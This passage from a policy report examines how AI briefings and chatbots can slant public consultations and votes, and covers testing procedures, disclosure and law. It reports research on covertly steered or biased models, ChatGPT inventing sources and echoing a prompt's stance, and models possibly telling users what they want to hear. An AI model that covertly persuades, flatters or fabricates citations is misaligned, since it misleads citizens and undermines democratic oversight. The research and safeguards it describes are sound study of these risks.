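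Participants who talked to a steered model saw an ordinary chat box, with nothing about the model's instructions. The prepared answers in the Lausanne experiment worked similarly. Whoever writes a council chatbot's instructions may therefore influence residents more than the model's own politics does.

### Explanations that make people follow the AI

Even without arguing a political case, an AI system can gain too much trust by explaining itself well. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to make 20 judgments each, such as whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. Three-quarters of them also saw a written explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. (The study calls these "narrative" explanations, meaning ordinary prose rather than stories.)

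People who saw explanations followed the AI more often but were no more accurate. The increase was clearest for the neutral style and shrank for the most extreme one, which suggests that people distrusted obvious attempts to persuade them. In an exploratory analysis, people followed the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong, which explains why their accuracy didn't improve.

These tasks had correct answers, as do some questions in a consultation, such as whether closing a street will push traffic onto the next one. If a narrator explains fluently why it won't, residents may accept the forecast whether or not it is sound, even if the narrator's tone is calm and neutral.

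### A chatbot for real ballot measures

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot on people who were about to vote, which is closer to civic use. They recruited 1,463 California voters in October 2024, a few weeks before the state voted on a higher minimum wage, local rent control, and tougher penalties for some theft and drug crimes. They assigned each voter one of the three measures. Half used the official voter guide online, and the other half used BallotBot, a chatbot running on a small version of GPT-4o that used the same guide to answer questions.

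The experiment had three stages:

1. **First survey:** participants took a quiz on the measure with their guide or chatbot at hand. The two groups did equally well on basic questions, but BallotBot users did 18% better on questions whose answers lay deeper in the guide, and took 10% less time over them.
2. **A week later:** they took a similar quiz without either tool. The groups' average scores no longer differed, nor did the quality of the reasons they gave for how they planned to vote.
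3. **After election day:** they reported whether and how they had voted. BallotBot had no clear effect on either.

BallotBot users may have lost their advantage for reasons other than forgetting. People could look up answers during the first quiz, so BallotBot may have helped them find facts that they never memorised. Both groups also kept access to their tool during the week, which gave voters with the guide time to catch up. The estimate of BallotBot's effect on votes is imprecise, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

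The chatbot had benefits that don't depend on memory. Its users were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer, and 73% more likely to explore other measures on the ballot. Ash and colleagues also found that people who used BallotBot more often during the week scored higher on the second quiz, while people who read the guide more often wrote better reasons for their vote. People chose how much to use the tools, so these differences may reflect the people rather than the tools. Still, the result for guide readers resembles Melumad and Yun's finding that people who put information together for themselves have more to say about it.

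A second voter chatbot had more encouraging results on participation. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a 2024 experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas that used non-partisan data from the website Ballotpedia. Users rated the AI guide as accurate and unbiased, and reported stronger intentions to vote than people who used their preferred source of election information. Intentions are weaker evidence than turnout, and users may rate a guide as unbiased even if it is biased.

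### How quickly a change of opinion fades

BallotBot wasn't meant to persuade anyone, so its results can't show how long persuasion lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some of their participants again after a month. The figures below show how far GPT-4o had shifted their views, compared with the control group.

| Format | Straight after | One month later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
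| Conversation, first set of issues | 8.8 points | 3.2 points | 36% |
| Conversation, wider set of issues | 9.0 points | 3.8 points | 42% |
| 200-word message | 6.1 points | 3.0 points | 50% |

Talking with the chatbot was at first clearly more persuasive than reading the written message, but a month later their effects were almost equal. The chatbot's extra influence may therefore fade soonest. The remaining three points are still a lasting change from a nine-minute conversation or a minute's reading.

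Nobody measured the weeks in between. If the effect shrank by the same proportion each day, nearly 80% of it would remain after one week and about a quarter after six. But people tend to forget fastest at the start, so the true figure after a week could be lower.

Studies suggest that frames written by people also lose their effect over time. The effect of Druckman and Nelson's newspaper articles had faded about ten days later, and Aldahoul and colleagues note that the effects of a single advertisement or news report typically decay within days or weeks. The effects of stories last longer than those of statistics, and careful readers tend to stick to the first message they receive. No study appears to have measured how quickly an AI narrator's analogy or emphasis loses its effect.

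Repeated use could renew a small shift in opinion before it fades, for example when someone returns to the same assistant every few days. Aldahoul and colleagues raise this as an open question, since their experiment measured opinions only once, straight after each conversation.

### When the consultation closes the same day

A consultation records what people think when they reply. Suppose a council asks residents to rate a plan from 0 to 100, and without any briefing they would average 46, slightly against. The council puts a chatbot next to the reply form, and it is as persuasive as GPT-4o was in the first set of conversations. Residents who reply straight away would average about 55. A month later the same people would average about 49, but the council would already have their replies and might have reported that the town was in favour.

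The short interval also leaves no time for a correction. In a consultation that stays open for six weeks, a resident may hear the other side from a neighbour or a leaflet before she replies, and competing frames often weaken each other. If she talks to the chatbot and submits the form in one sitting, she has only what the chatbot told her and what she already knew.

People can reply to a consultation as soon as they have read the material, so a long consultation doesn't guarantee a long interval between reading and replying. A Swiss voter has weeks to return her ballot by post, but she can fill it in the same evening she asks an AI system about it. In a citizens' assembly, members may hear a briefing in the morning and draft principles from it in the afternoon. Even if the briefing's influence on their opinions has worn off by the second weekend, they will be editing a text they wrote while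 that influence was strong.

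## How to draft and test a fair AI briefing

People can read a briefing and reply in one sitting, so the best time to correct a slant is before participants see it. Organisers can do this while drafting and again after testing the draft on people who won't take part in the consultation. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards separately, but nobody appears to have tested a complete procedure on an AI briefing.

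### What counts as fair

No wording is neutral in every respect, so organisers need a standard they can check a draft against.

| Standard | How to check a draft | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space | Count the words or minutes each side gets | Weak arguments and missing options |
| Approval by opponents | Ask people on each side whether the draft states their case fairly | People without an organisation, and points both sides prefer to leave out |
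| Agreement with informed deliberators | Compare how the draft moves opinion with how a well-run deliberation moved it | Any slant in the deliberation's own briefing |

Equal space is the easiest standard to check, because a clerk can count words without knowing anything about drainage. But equal length doesn't mean equal influence, as the experiments on strong and weak frames showed. Equal space can also misrepresent the evidence. If every engineer who has studied a street thinks its drains are adequate, a briefing shouldn't give half its length to one resident's doubts.

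Having opponents approve the briefing takes more work but checks the quality of the arguments. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Evaluation of a Citizens’ Jury and survey process* (2025) describes this process for a 30-member jury on assisted dying in England. A content group of four experts, chosen for a balance of views, reviewed all the information the jury would see and advised on definitions and speakers. Four campaigning organisations each sent a speaker, who set out their main points on a standard written form.

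The evaluator, who observed the meetings and interviewed jurors and organisers, concluded that the process was balanced. She had no unreviewed briefing for comparison, so her evaluation can't show how much slant the group removed. Reviewers with opposing views can also overlook the same thing. American politicians, for example, argued over when to go to war with Iraq and left out negotiation.

### Using deliberation as the standard

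In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose judging an AI system's influence by comparing it with what happens in Deliberative Polls. They took 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, voting, energy and how chatbots should behave from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They asked 4,088 Americans for their views on some of these proposals before and after a conversation with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the proposals, and the rest talked about travel.

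According to the supplement to *DeliberationBench*, the models' only instruction in the policy conversations was not to reveal their name or maker. Although nobody told the models to persuade, people's individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for general political questions, and by 1.30 points for questions about chatbots. Some of that movement is probably noise, because people rarely answer the same question exactly the same way twice.

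Across the proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls. The relationship was statistically significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01) and did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects, but only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, too few to reveal modest differences between the models.

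Hewitt and colleagues treat a shift in opinion like the one in a Deliberative Poll as a good sign. They argue that poll participants get vetted evidence and hear opposing views, so they change their minds mostly for reasons they would endorse. People who disagree about taxes can also agree that this is a fair way to think about taxes. However, there are several reasons to doubt that a similar shift means similar quality.

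- **Size.** A correlation ignores how far opinion moves. If a poll raised average support for each proposal by half a point and a chatbot raised it by two points for every half, the correlation would be perfect, although the chatbot had four times the influence.
- **Spread.** Opinions moved closer together in the polls but slightly further apart after the AI conversations, although the difference from the travel group was not significant (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell people what they want to hear, but they did not test this.
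- **The poll's own briefing.** Experts choose what goes into the material, and opinions in a deliberation often move most when people receive information. If a poll's briefing leaned one way, a model that leaned the same way would score well.
- **New evidence.** A model might move people in the opposite direction because it has better or more recent information. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and other subjects because the relevant facts had changed since the polls.

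The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) ran its poll on chatbots with Meta, which makes one of the six models that Hewitt and colleagues tested. An advisory committee vetted the briefing, and each proposal came with arguments for and against. There is no sign that Meta's involvement skewed the material, but a standard for judging AI companies should ideally not depend on a process that one of them helped run.

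A model therefore deserves a closer look if it moves people in the opposite direction to a Deliberative Poll, but moving them in the same direction doesn't show that it is fair. The benchmark also tests conversations about national issues, and a council redesigning a street will have no such poll to compare against. For most consultations, approval by opponents is probably the best main standard, with a word count as a quick check.

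### A drafting procedure

A council could apply that standard in six steps. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| Give the narrator a fixed fact pack with a source for every fact | AI agents in the Lausanne experiment almost always kept to one |
| Include costs and alternatives | People asked about missing costs; nobody compared briefings with and without them |
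| List every analogy and where it fails | Nothing directly |
| Give at least two opposed comparisons for each key quantity | Opposed frames written by people, but not opposed analogies from AI |
| Make costs as vivid as benefits | The effects of vivid details on memory, but not this remedy |
| Have people who disagree review the draft | Used in real juries, without a comparison group |

Hausladen and colleagues put their entire fact pack into the agents' instructions and gave them no way to search for more, so anyone could check everything the agents had been given. The restriction made answers shorter, and several participants complained that the factual agent didn't really answer their questions. When people asked about a topic in the briefing, 75% of their questions went beyond the information it gave, so a fact pack should contain much more than the briefing.

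The briefing should also include the price, the length of the building work, the people who would lose something, the option of doing nothing and any serious rival plan. In the Lausanne experiment, 15% of participants asked how long the work would take. After pilot sessions, the researchers had expected questions about the missing cost and timetable.

A narrator without a fact pack may invent its sources. Mowbray (2024), in *How AI could help citizens’ assemblies make well-informed decisions*, describes research she did as a public policy student at the University of Bath. She asked ChatGPT for briefing material and judged the results herself. It wrote clear, helpful summaries of the ethical and legal questions around assisted dying, but it often cited papers, articles and websites that didn't exist. It also tended to agree with the stance of her prompts.

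Checking whether a source is real can be hard. Ministers presented a net zero strategy to Parliament in October 2021, and the UK government's *Forewords* (2021) introduce it. But when ChatGPT listed a British government net zero strategy, Mowbray used it as an example of a false source and wrote that there was no such document. Someone has to open every source to catch invented ones without throwing out real ones.

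Today's models are far better than the ChatGPT of early 2024, and many can search the web, so Mowbray's results are a poor guide to how often current models invent sources. The tendency to agree with a prompt matters more for the procedure. An official who asks for "a briefing on how our new paving will reduce flooding" has already suggested the answer. The official could more safely ask for a briefing on what the paving would and wouldn't do, based only on the fact pack.

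### Ten bathtubs or two millimetres of rain

The "sponge" paving in the Lausanne experiment shows how the steps on analogies would apply. The plan would replace about 100 square metres of asphalt with tiles, so the layer beneath them could hold 2,000 litres of water, which the narrator described as ten bathtubs.

That is enough for 20 millimetres of rain falling directly on the paving. But water also runs in from the surrounding street, and the narrator didn't mention how large an area would drain into the paving. If it were 1,000 square metres, the layer would be full after only 2 millimetres of rain:

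2,000 litres / 1,000 square metres = 2 litres per square metre = 2 mm

The drafter would enter each comparison in a list like this one.

| Comparison | What it suggests | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ten bathtubs | The paving holds a lot of water | Ignores the area the rain falls on |
| 20 mm of rain on the paving | The paving copes with a heavy shower | Ignores water running in from the street |
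| 2 mm of rain on the street | A light shower fills the paving | Assumes all the water from 1,000 square metres reaches it, and ignores what drains away meanwhile |

The word "sponge" belongs on the list too. It suggests that the ground will soak up whatever falls on it, but the ground can fill up or clog with silt.

Reviewers would probably disagree about which comparison to use. A resident with a cellar might call the bathtub comparison misleading. A supporter of the plan might reply that the paving is meant to water the trees, so a figure about storms makes it look useless. Better wording can't settle this, because the right comparison depends on how the street drains. The reviewers would therefore send the drafter back to the engineers for the real area.

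If the engineers confirmed 1,000 square metres, the briefing could give the paving's capacity and the rainfall in the same unit: "The new paving can hold up to 2,000 litres, or about ten bathtubs. A storm that drops 20 millimetres of rain on the street would bring about 100 bathtubs, so most of the water would still go into the drains." Someone who remembers the bathtubs can then use them to remember the limitation too.

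Ten opposed comparisons, at 40 extra words each, would take up 400 words, or 22% of the script for a 12-minute podcast, so the drafter should save them for the few quantities most likely to affect people's views, such as the price, the number of parking spaces or the amount of rain.

### Making the costs vivid

Balanced comparisons don't help much if only the benefits are illustrated with scenes and people. In the Lausanne experiment, nearly two-thirds of what participants wrote from memory about parking also mentioned the greenery that would replace it. Linking the two may be fair, since removing the parking makes room for trees, but the narrator could also have illustrated the loss of parking by describing a plumber carrying a boiler from the next street.

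Any person described in a briefing, such as a plumber, should be real. Mowbray found that ChatGPT's briefings contained no case studies or personal testimony, and she worried that cold facts alone would make it harder for assembly members to engage with one another. An AI narrator can add personal stories only by inventing people or by using accounts that somebody has collected. Organisers therefore need to interview people who expect to lose from a plan as well as those who expect to gain, and include both sets of accounts in the fact pack.

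The assisted dying jury heard from patients on both sides. One juror, who had arrived leaning in favour, told the evaluator that she began to waver after hearing from opponents, partly because they spoke about how people might come to view disabled lives, which she hadn't considered before. Vivid testimony had given her an argument that a summary of the legal position might have left out. Most of the jury still concluded that the law should allow assisted dying for people with terminal conditions.

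### Testing the draft on people

Reviewers can judge whether an analogy looks fair, but they can't see how it affects people who read it once. The council can test this by randomly assigning people to versions that differ only in the analogy, then comparing three results.

- **Recall:** how many points from each side people remember. If readers of the bathtub version recall 3.1 benefits and 1.4 costs on average, and readers of the rain version recall 2.6 and 2.2, the bathtubs favour the plan (the numbers are invented).
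- **Arguments:** what people write when asked for their views. Whoever sorts the answers shouldn't know which version each person read.
- **Votes:** whether people support the plan, both as a yes or no and on a scale.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. A common formula for comparing two averages is:

people per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here, d is Cohen's d. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance, called its power, of detecting an effect that exists. Detecting Sopory and Dillard's average effect for a metaphor, d = 0.14, requires about 800 people per version.

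| Effect to detect | Cohen's d | People per version |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in recall, Lausanne experiment | 0.58 | 50 |
| Metaphors that organise a whole message | 0.22 | 320 |
| Average metaphor, Sopory and Dillard | 0.14 | 800 |
| Single metaphorical words | 0.04 | 9,800 |

These figures assume that people give their opinion on a scale. A yes-or-no vote carries less information, so the same shift of 0.14 would take about 1,250 people per version to detect. Asking people to rate their opinion before the briefing as well as afterwards reduces the number needed. If the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.7, about 410 people per version would be enough.

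If a test with 800 people per version finds no difference, a council can rule out large effects but not small ones. Even with identical averages, the true effect could be about 0.1 standard deviations in either direction, enough to turn an even split into 54% to 46%.

If two versions produce different votes, the test can't show which is fair. A campaigner could also use the test to find the most persuasive analogy. The council should therefore decide beforehand what it will do with the results. It might publish both analogies together if votes differ, and otherwise choose the version whose readers remember the two sides most evenly. The council should never choose a version because it wins more support.

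Test participants should live elsewhere, because testing the briefing on residents would influence the consultation before it opened. Hausladen and colleagues argue that outsiders can still reveal what a briefing leaves out. Outsiders are less useful for predicting a vote, because the decision won't affect their own parking.

Comparing whole meetings gives much weaker evidence. *AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action* (Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby, 2026) describes a field study in Kirklees, England, in which one small citizens' panel had an AI assistant with local knowledge and another did not. Such a study can show how residents use an assistant, but with only one panel of each kind, any difference in what they propose could be due to differences between the panels' members.

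### Why an AI audience can't replace people

Companies now sell simulated audiences, in which AI models play members of the public. Hausladen and colleagues accept that these could suggest questions people might ask, but point out that they can't show what share of real people need to ask them. A council can use that share to judge how serious an omission from the briefing is.

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two options in moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas, then reworded each case without changing its facts. The models changed their decision in 28.6% of cases on average, which is another reason for caution. The table shows the range across three small open models and how often they changed their decision after an ordinary paraphrase with no deliberate framing.

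| Rewording | Decisions changed | After an ordinary paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Stressing different values | 36–47% | 18–22% |
| Stressing short-term or long-term results | 23–38% | 16–23% |
| More vivid description | 9–17% | 11–19% |

Vivid wording affected the models no more than a paraphrase did. Experiments on attitudes suggest that people respond to vividness more than that, so simulated residents might approve a one-sided scene that would influence real residents. The models also responded strongly to values, so if a council uses one to check a draft for slant, the slant may affect the model's judgment.

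### Instructions and technical fixes

The easiest safeguard is to tell the AI system to be unbiased. Alessa and colleagues tested this as one of 18 fixes for errors and distortions in AI output. Their prompt told the model to be "an unbiased summarizer" that did not omit parts of a text or change its tone. With one small Llama model, the share of news summaries whose tone changed fell from 21.9% to 21.0%, while the share for product reviews rose from 14.5% to 15.2%.

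They also adjusted the model's word selection to make negative words less likely. This reduced the share of product review summaries that changed the review's tone to 13.6%, or nine fewer in every 1,000. But the share that relied heavily on the beginning of the review rose from 7.0% to 18.4%. Suppressing negative words would also be a poor fix for a consultation, since people often need them to express objections.

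A third method divided each text into a beginning, middle and end, summarised each part separately and joined the results. These summaries covered more of the source but favoured its beginning more often than before. The models tested were small and older, and a change of tone is a poor measure of framing. Even so, the results suggest that fixing one kind of slant can make another worse, so organisers should check for both.

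Hwang and colleagues found that simple instructions made models' decisions more sensitive to framing. Their method, VALIGN, ties a model's decisions to a stable set of values and removes the parts of its internal state that respond to vividness and time horizon. VALIGN consistently reduced how often framing changed a decision. But it needs access to the model's internal workings, which a council renting a commercial system won't have. Hwang and colleagues also tested it on choices a model makes, not on explanations it writes for citizens.

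### What developers' own tests cover

Anthropic and OpenAI also test their models for political even-handedness, and both published their tests in late 2025. Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of matching requests from opposite political sides, such as to write an essay for a policy and another against it, and compares the quality of the answers. OpenAI's test uses questions about the same subjects in neutral and politically charged wording. AI models grade the answers in both tests.

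Paired requests are a good way to find the fault that Kennedy and colleagues reported, in which a model writes a stronger case for one side. But the companies' tests concentrate on American politics, and a dispute over paving or parking may not divide people by party. A model could treat Democrats and Republicans identically and still favour the council whose documents it is summarising. Councils can use the same method to test for this by asking their narrator for the best case for the plan and the best case against it, then giving both to the reviewers.

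### What it costs

Review takes time, mostly from experts and staff. The Nuffield Council's content group met three times and its nine-member advisory board four times, and the board needed an extra meeting to choose speakers. Some people involved thought the two bodies could have merged, or that a one-day workshop could have replaced the content group's meetings. Such a workshop is probably more realistic for a council with a single briefing to check.

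Testing three versions with 800 people each would require 2,400 participants. Paying each £3 for 15 minutes would cost £7,200, plus fees and staff time. That is a small sum for a national consultation, but a town asking about one street might reasonably use only reviewers with opposing views and a pilot with 50 people, which would reveal missing facts and large gaps in recall. Councils could also share results. Many will have to explain paving that absorbs rain, and they could all rely on one good test of the bathtub comparison, as long as each used its own drainage figures.

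These methods work best for a fixed text or recording, which stays the same after people have approved it. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, and the quality of its answers can vary even when the model doesn't change. A council can test only a sample of them, and needs to test again whenever the developer updates the model.

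## What labels, warnings and law can do

Some slant will get past reviewers and pilot tests. The simplest remaining safeguard is to warn readers that an AI system wrote the text and may be biased, but the best experiments on such warnings found that they didn't work.

### Warnings that changed nothing

The experiments tested AI writing assistants, which suggest the next words as someone types. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant influenced both the opinions in their posts, which another 500 people judged, and their answers to a survey afterwards.

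Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, including Jakesch, ran two further experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes them. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. Some wrote without help. Others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which they could accept by pressing tab. The researchers had told the model to favour the tests. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing but had no assistant.

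On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote without help. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of its words shifted toward its position. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so a briefing that people only read would probably influence them less than an assistant that helps them write their reply.

The second experiment tested warnings. The researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions and, weeks later, had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They told some participants before the writing task, and others straight after it, that the assistant, now running on GPT-4, was biased. Neither message reduced the shift in participants' attitudes.

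Few people noticed the bias for themselves. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects, used models that newer ones have replaced, and made the assistant biased on purpose. The shift they found was more than twice as large as the one Shu and colleagues got from deliberately liberal history summaries, so it is a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary AI briefing. It is more relevant to what could happen if a council added AI writing help to its reply form. Officials would then read arguments that came partly from the council's own software, and most of the residents who sent those arguments would regard them as their own.

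The experiments don't explain why the warnings failed. Williams-Ceci raises the possibility that the biased arguments were easier to bring to mind. If so, a warning would do little, because telling people that an argument came from a biased source doesn't give them the missing argument. A counter-frame does, which may be why competing frames weaken each other but general warnings don't weaken them. Nobody appears to have compared a warning with a counter-frame on an AI briefing.

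### What a label costs

A label is milder than a warning, since it tells people only that an AI system produced the text. Karell and colleagues put one above half of their history summaries. Readers of the labelled AI summaries did slightly but not significantly better on the factual questions than readers of the unlabelled ones, so a label doesn't seem to stop people from learning. The experiment measured knowledge, so it can't show whether a label makes people more resistant to a slant.

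The harm may come earlier, when people decide whether to take part. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people chosen to resemble the German adult population. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in an online discussion, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or translating. Three tasks, chosen at random, were assigned to AI tools and the other three to people.

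| | People do the task | AI does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expected good quality | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Willingness fell by 0.30 points on the original seven-point scale, a Cohen's d of about 0.15. That is small, but among 1,000 people it would mean 74 fewer willing to come. The drop was larger among people who saw more risk in AI and smaller among those who saw more benefit. General attitudes to technology made no difference. Of the 761 people who had at least once shown no interest in an AI-run format, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason.

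None of these people used an AI system, and what they said about an imaginary discussion may not match what they would do. But if some did stay away, a consultation would mainly lose people who are wary of AI. This could distort the result on any question where they differ from their neighbours, such as whether to install cameras that read number plates.

### Why organisers should disclose AI anyway

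A council has two good reasons to disclose its use of AI, even though a label might put some residents off and there is no sign in this evidence that it would protect the rest. Neither reason depends on making readers more resistant.

The first is consent. If some residents would not take part in a process run by AI, a council that hides the AI gets their participation by withholding something that matters to them. The council can instead offer these residents a version that a person wrote, or a phone number that a person answers.

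Disclosure also lets other people check the briefing. Most residents will never examine a narrator's instructions, but a local reporter or a residents' group might, and they can't ask for instructions they don't know exist. The label "written with AI" is too vague for this purpose. A useful label would name the documents the narrator used, the person who approved the text and the place where anyone can read the instructions.

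### The option that Haringey left out

English law deals more with what a briefing omits than with who or what wrote it. Under the UK government's *Consultation Principles 2018*, departments should use plain English, consult while a policy is still at a formative stage, and not ask about matters on which they already have a final view. Under the earlier *Consultation Principles 2016*, they should give enough information to ensure that people understand the issues. A one-sided analogy arguably fails that test, but the principles have no legal force.

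Courts can enforce a stricter standard. The main authority is the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014), a case about a consultation letter and booklet. The government had abolished a national benefit that helped poorer households pay council tax, a local property tax, and told councils to design their own schemes with about 10% less money. In August 2012, Haringey began consulting on its scheme and hand-delivered the letter and booklet to the 36,000 households that received the benefit.

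The letter described a shortfall of up to £5.7 million and continued, in bold type, "This means that" the new scheme would affect the help given to everyone below pensionable age. But Haringey could instead have raised council tax, cut services or drawn on its reserves of £76.8 million. The booklet mentioned none of these options. Its first question was whether all working-age recipients should bear the cut equally, as if the only choice left was how to share it out.

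The lower courts had thought the other options so obvious that the consultation didn't need to mention them. But of the 1,251 people who returned the questionnaire, about ten suggested cutting services and about as many suggested raising the tax. The Supreme Court ruled the consultation unlawful.

Lord Wilson relied on four requirements that a barrister, Stephen Sedley, had put to a court in the 1980s:

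1. The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposal intelligently and respond.
3. It must allow them enough time.
4. It must conscientiously take their replies into account.

Lord Reed put more weight on the purpose of the particular statute, which he took to be public participation. To take part meaningfully, people needed "an outline of the realistic alternatives" and the main reasons for the council's choice. Neither judge required a long explanation. Birmingham had outlined the alternatives in a few lines, telling residents that keeping the old level of support would mean raising council tax by about 4.4%, cutting services or doing some of both. Some consultations don't have to describe rejected options at all. Lord Reed cited one on closing a particular court, where people could give a useful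 answer without knowing the alternatives.

The case matters for AI narrators because the judges based their decision on the impression the words gave. They objected to "this means that" because it presented a choice as a consequence, and an analogy can do the same. For example, a narrator might explain a council's budget by saying that "a family whose wages fall has to spend less". The figures around that sentence could all be correct, but the analogy leaves out the options of raising tax and using reserves. A court would probably ask whether the rest of the briefing corrected the impression, as Lord Wilson did with Haringey's booklet.

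The Lausanne video's comparison to ten bathtubs would be harder to challenge, because it hides a limit of the paving but doesn't change how the alternatives are presented. A resident would have to argue that nobody could respond intelligently without knowing how much of the street drains into the paving. She might win if flooding were the main reason for the plan, but the ruling doesn't clearly cover that argument.

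Even a successful challenge may come too late. The Supreme Court ruled in October 2014, nearly two years after the consultation closed. It declared the consultation unlawful but declined to order a new one, because the scheme would by then have been running for two years.

### When English law requires a consultation at all

These requirements protect people only where an authority consults. English law imposes no general duty to consult, according to *Policy Squared?* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026). A duty arises when a statute imposes it, when the authority has clearly promised to consult or has an established practice of consulting, or when failing to consult would be conspicuously unfair.

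In September 2026, three senior ministers told their colleagues to consult less. Their letter, HM Treasury's *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (2026), limits formal consultation to cases where a statute requires it, leaving it out would be conspicuously unfair, or ministers see a good case for it. A past promise or practice would no longer be enough to require consultation. Kumar-Banerjee doubts that these criteria will narrow the existing duties much. Repealing statutes, which the letter also proposes, could narrow them more. The Cabinet Office's *‘Box-ticking’ consultations scrapped to speed up delivery* (2026) reports about 7,000 statutory consultation duties, counted with an AI tool.

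The ministers want people involved earlier and less formally instead. An AI narrator could fit this approach well, since a chatbot at a workshop is quicker to set up than a 12-week consultation. In the Coughlan case, about a home for disabled people, the Court of Appeal held that an authority that chooses to consult must do so properly, even if no law required it to consult. But a workshop with a chatbot may not count as a consultation, and residents would then have little legal protection against a slanted briefing.

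### A vote annulled over a wrong figure

Official information before a binding vote usually has to meet a higher standard, and a Swiss case shows how far a court may go. In February 2016, Swiss voters narrowly rejected an initiative against the "marriage penalty", the extra tax some couples pay because they are married. The government had told voters that about 80,000 two-income couples were affected, but in 2018 it admitted that the number was about 454,000.

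In April 2019 the Federal Supreme Court annulled the result, the first time it had done so for a nationwide vote. The error was large and concerned a central fact, and only 50.8% had voted no, so correct information might have changed the outcome. The committee behind the initiative withdrew it, so there was no second vote. In the 2011 case on corporate tax reform, the court had criticised the official information but let the vote stand.

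A slanted analogy would be much weaker grounds for annulment. The Swiss duty to be objective and transparent covers true but misleading statements, so a voter could complain about an analogy. But she would have to show that it might have changed the result, and the evidence on metaphors suggests an effect of a few percentage points at most in ordinary conditions. That could be enough in a vote as close as the one in 2016, but a court could not count how many voters the analogy had swayed.

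The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, comes closest to addressing slant directly. Its code of good practice on referendums requires authorities to provide objective information. An official explanatory report must present both the government's view and the opposing view in a balanced way, and the question must not mislead voters or suggest an answer. A report that gave one side a vivid comparison and the other a bare number would be hard to call balanced. However, the code is guidance for states, and it covers referendums, not consultations.

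### What the EU AI Act reaches

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the systems themselves. Three of its rules could apply to an AI narrator in an EU country.

| Rule | What it covers | Start date in the act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulation | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
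| Transparency | Telling people when they are talking to an AI system, and disclosing some AI-made content | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems | Among others, systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote | 2 August 2026 |

The **ban on manipulation** would hardly ever apply to a true but slanted analogy. Someone would have to show that the analogy seriously impaired people's ability to make an informed decision and was likely to harm them significantly, and comparing a street to a living room does neither.

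The transparency rules require disclosure of AI use but not of any bias in the AI's output. A publisher of AI text on matters of public interest doesn't have to disclose the AI if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it, so a council that reviews its drafts carefully could publish a written briefing without a label. This exception doesn't cover chatbots, although their makers can skip the notice where it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI.

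Whether a system counts as **high-risk** depends on what it is for. A campaign chatbot that urges people to vote no probably would, and its developer would have to assess risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. An official narrator meant only to inform voters probably would not, even if its comparisons were slanted. Narrators used in consultations probably fall outside the category too, because a consultation isn't a vote. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, to December 2027 at the latest, so organisers should check which date applies before relying on them.

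None of these laws gives residents a quick way to object to a misleading comparison while a consultation is open, so organisers would have to provide one.

### Remedies while the consultation is open

Most of the remedies below are inexpensive. Researchers have tested the ideas behind some of them, but have not tested any of the remedies on an AI briefing.

The council would publish a **public log** of the narrator's instructions, its source documents, the model and version, the final script and every later change, with dates. The instructions matter most, because in the experiments by Aldahoul and colleagues a chatbot's instructions to argue had far more influence than its political lean. Anyone who read a log of the Lausanne agents would have seen that their prepared answers favoured the redesign. Residents should also be able to save their own conversations with a chatbot, since nobody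 else will have received quite the same answers.

**Links to sources.** Each comparison would link to the source page and the calculation behind it. Melumad and Yun found that people with an AI summary rarely felt a need to open links, so the links would mainly help reporters, campaigners and a few local residents who are engineers. Having these few people check may be enough if they have somewhere to report what they find.

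**A right to challenge a comparison.** For the ten bathtubs, it could work like this:

1. A resident with a cellar writes that the comparison ignores water running in from the rest of the street.
2. Someone outside the project team publishes an answer within five working days.
3. If the resident is right, the council puts the missing comparison beside the old one and records the change in the log.
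4. It contacts everyone who has already replied and lets them change their answer.

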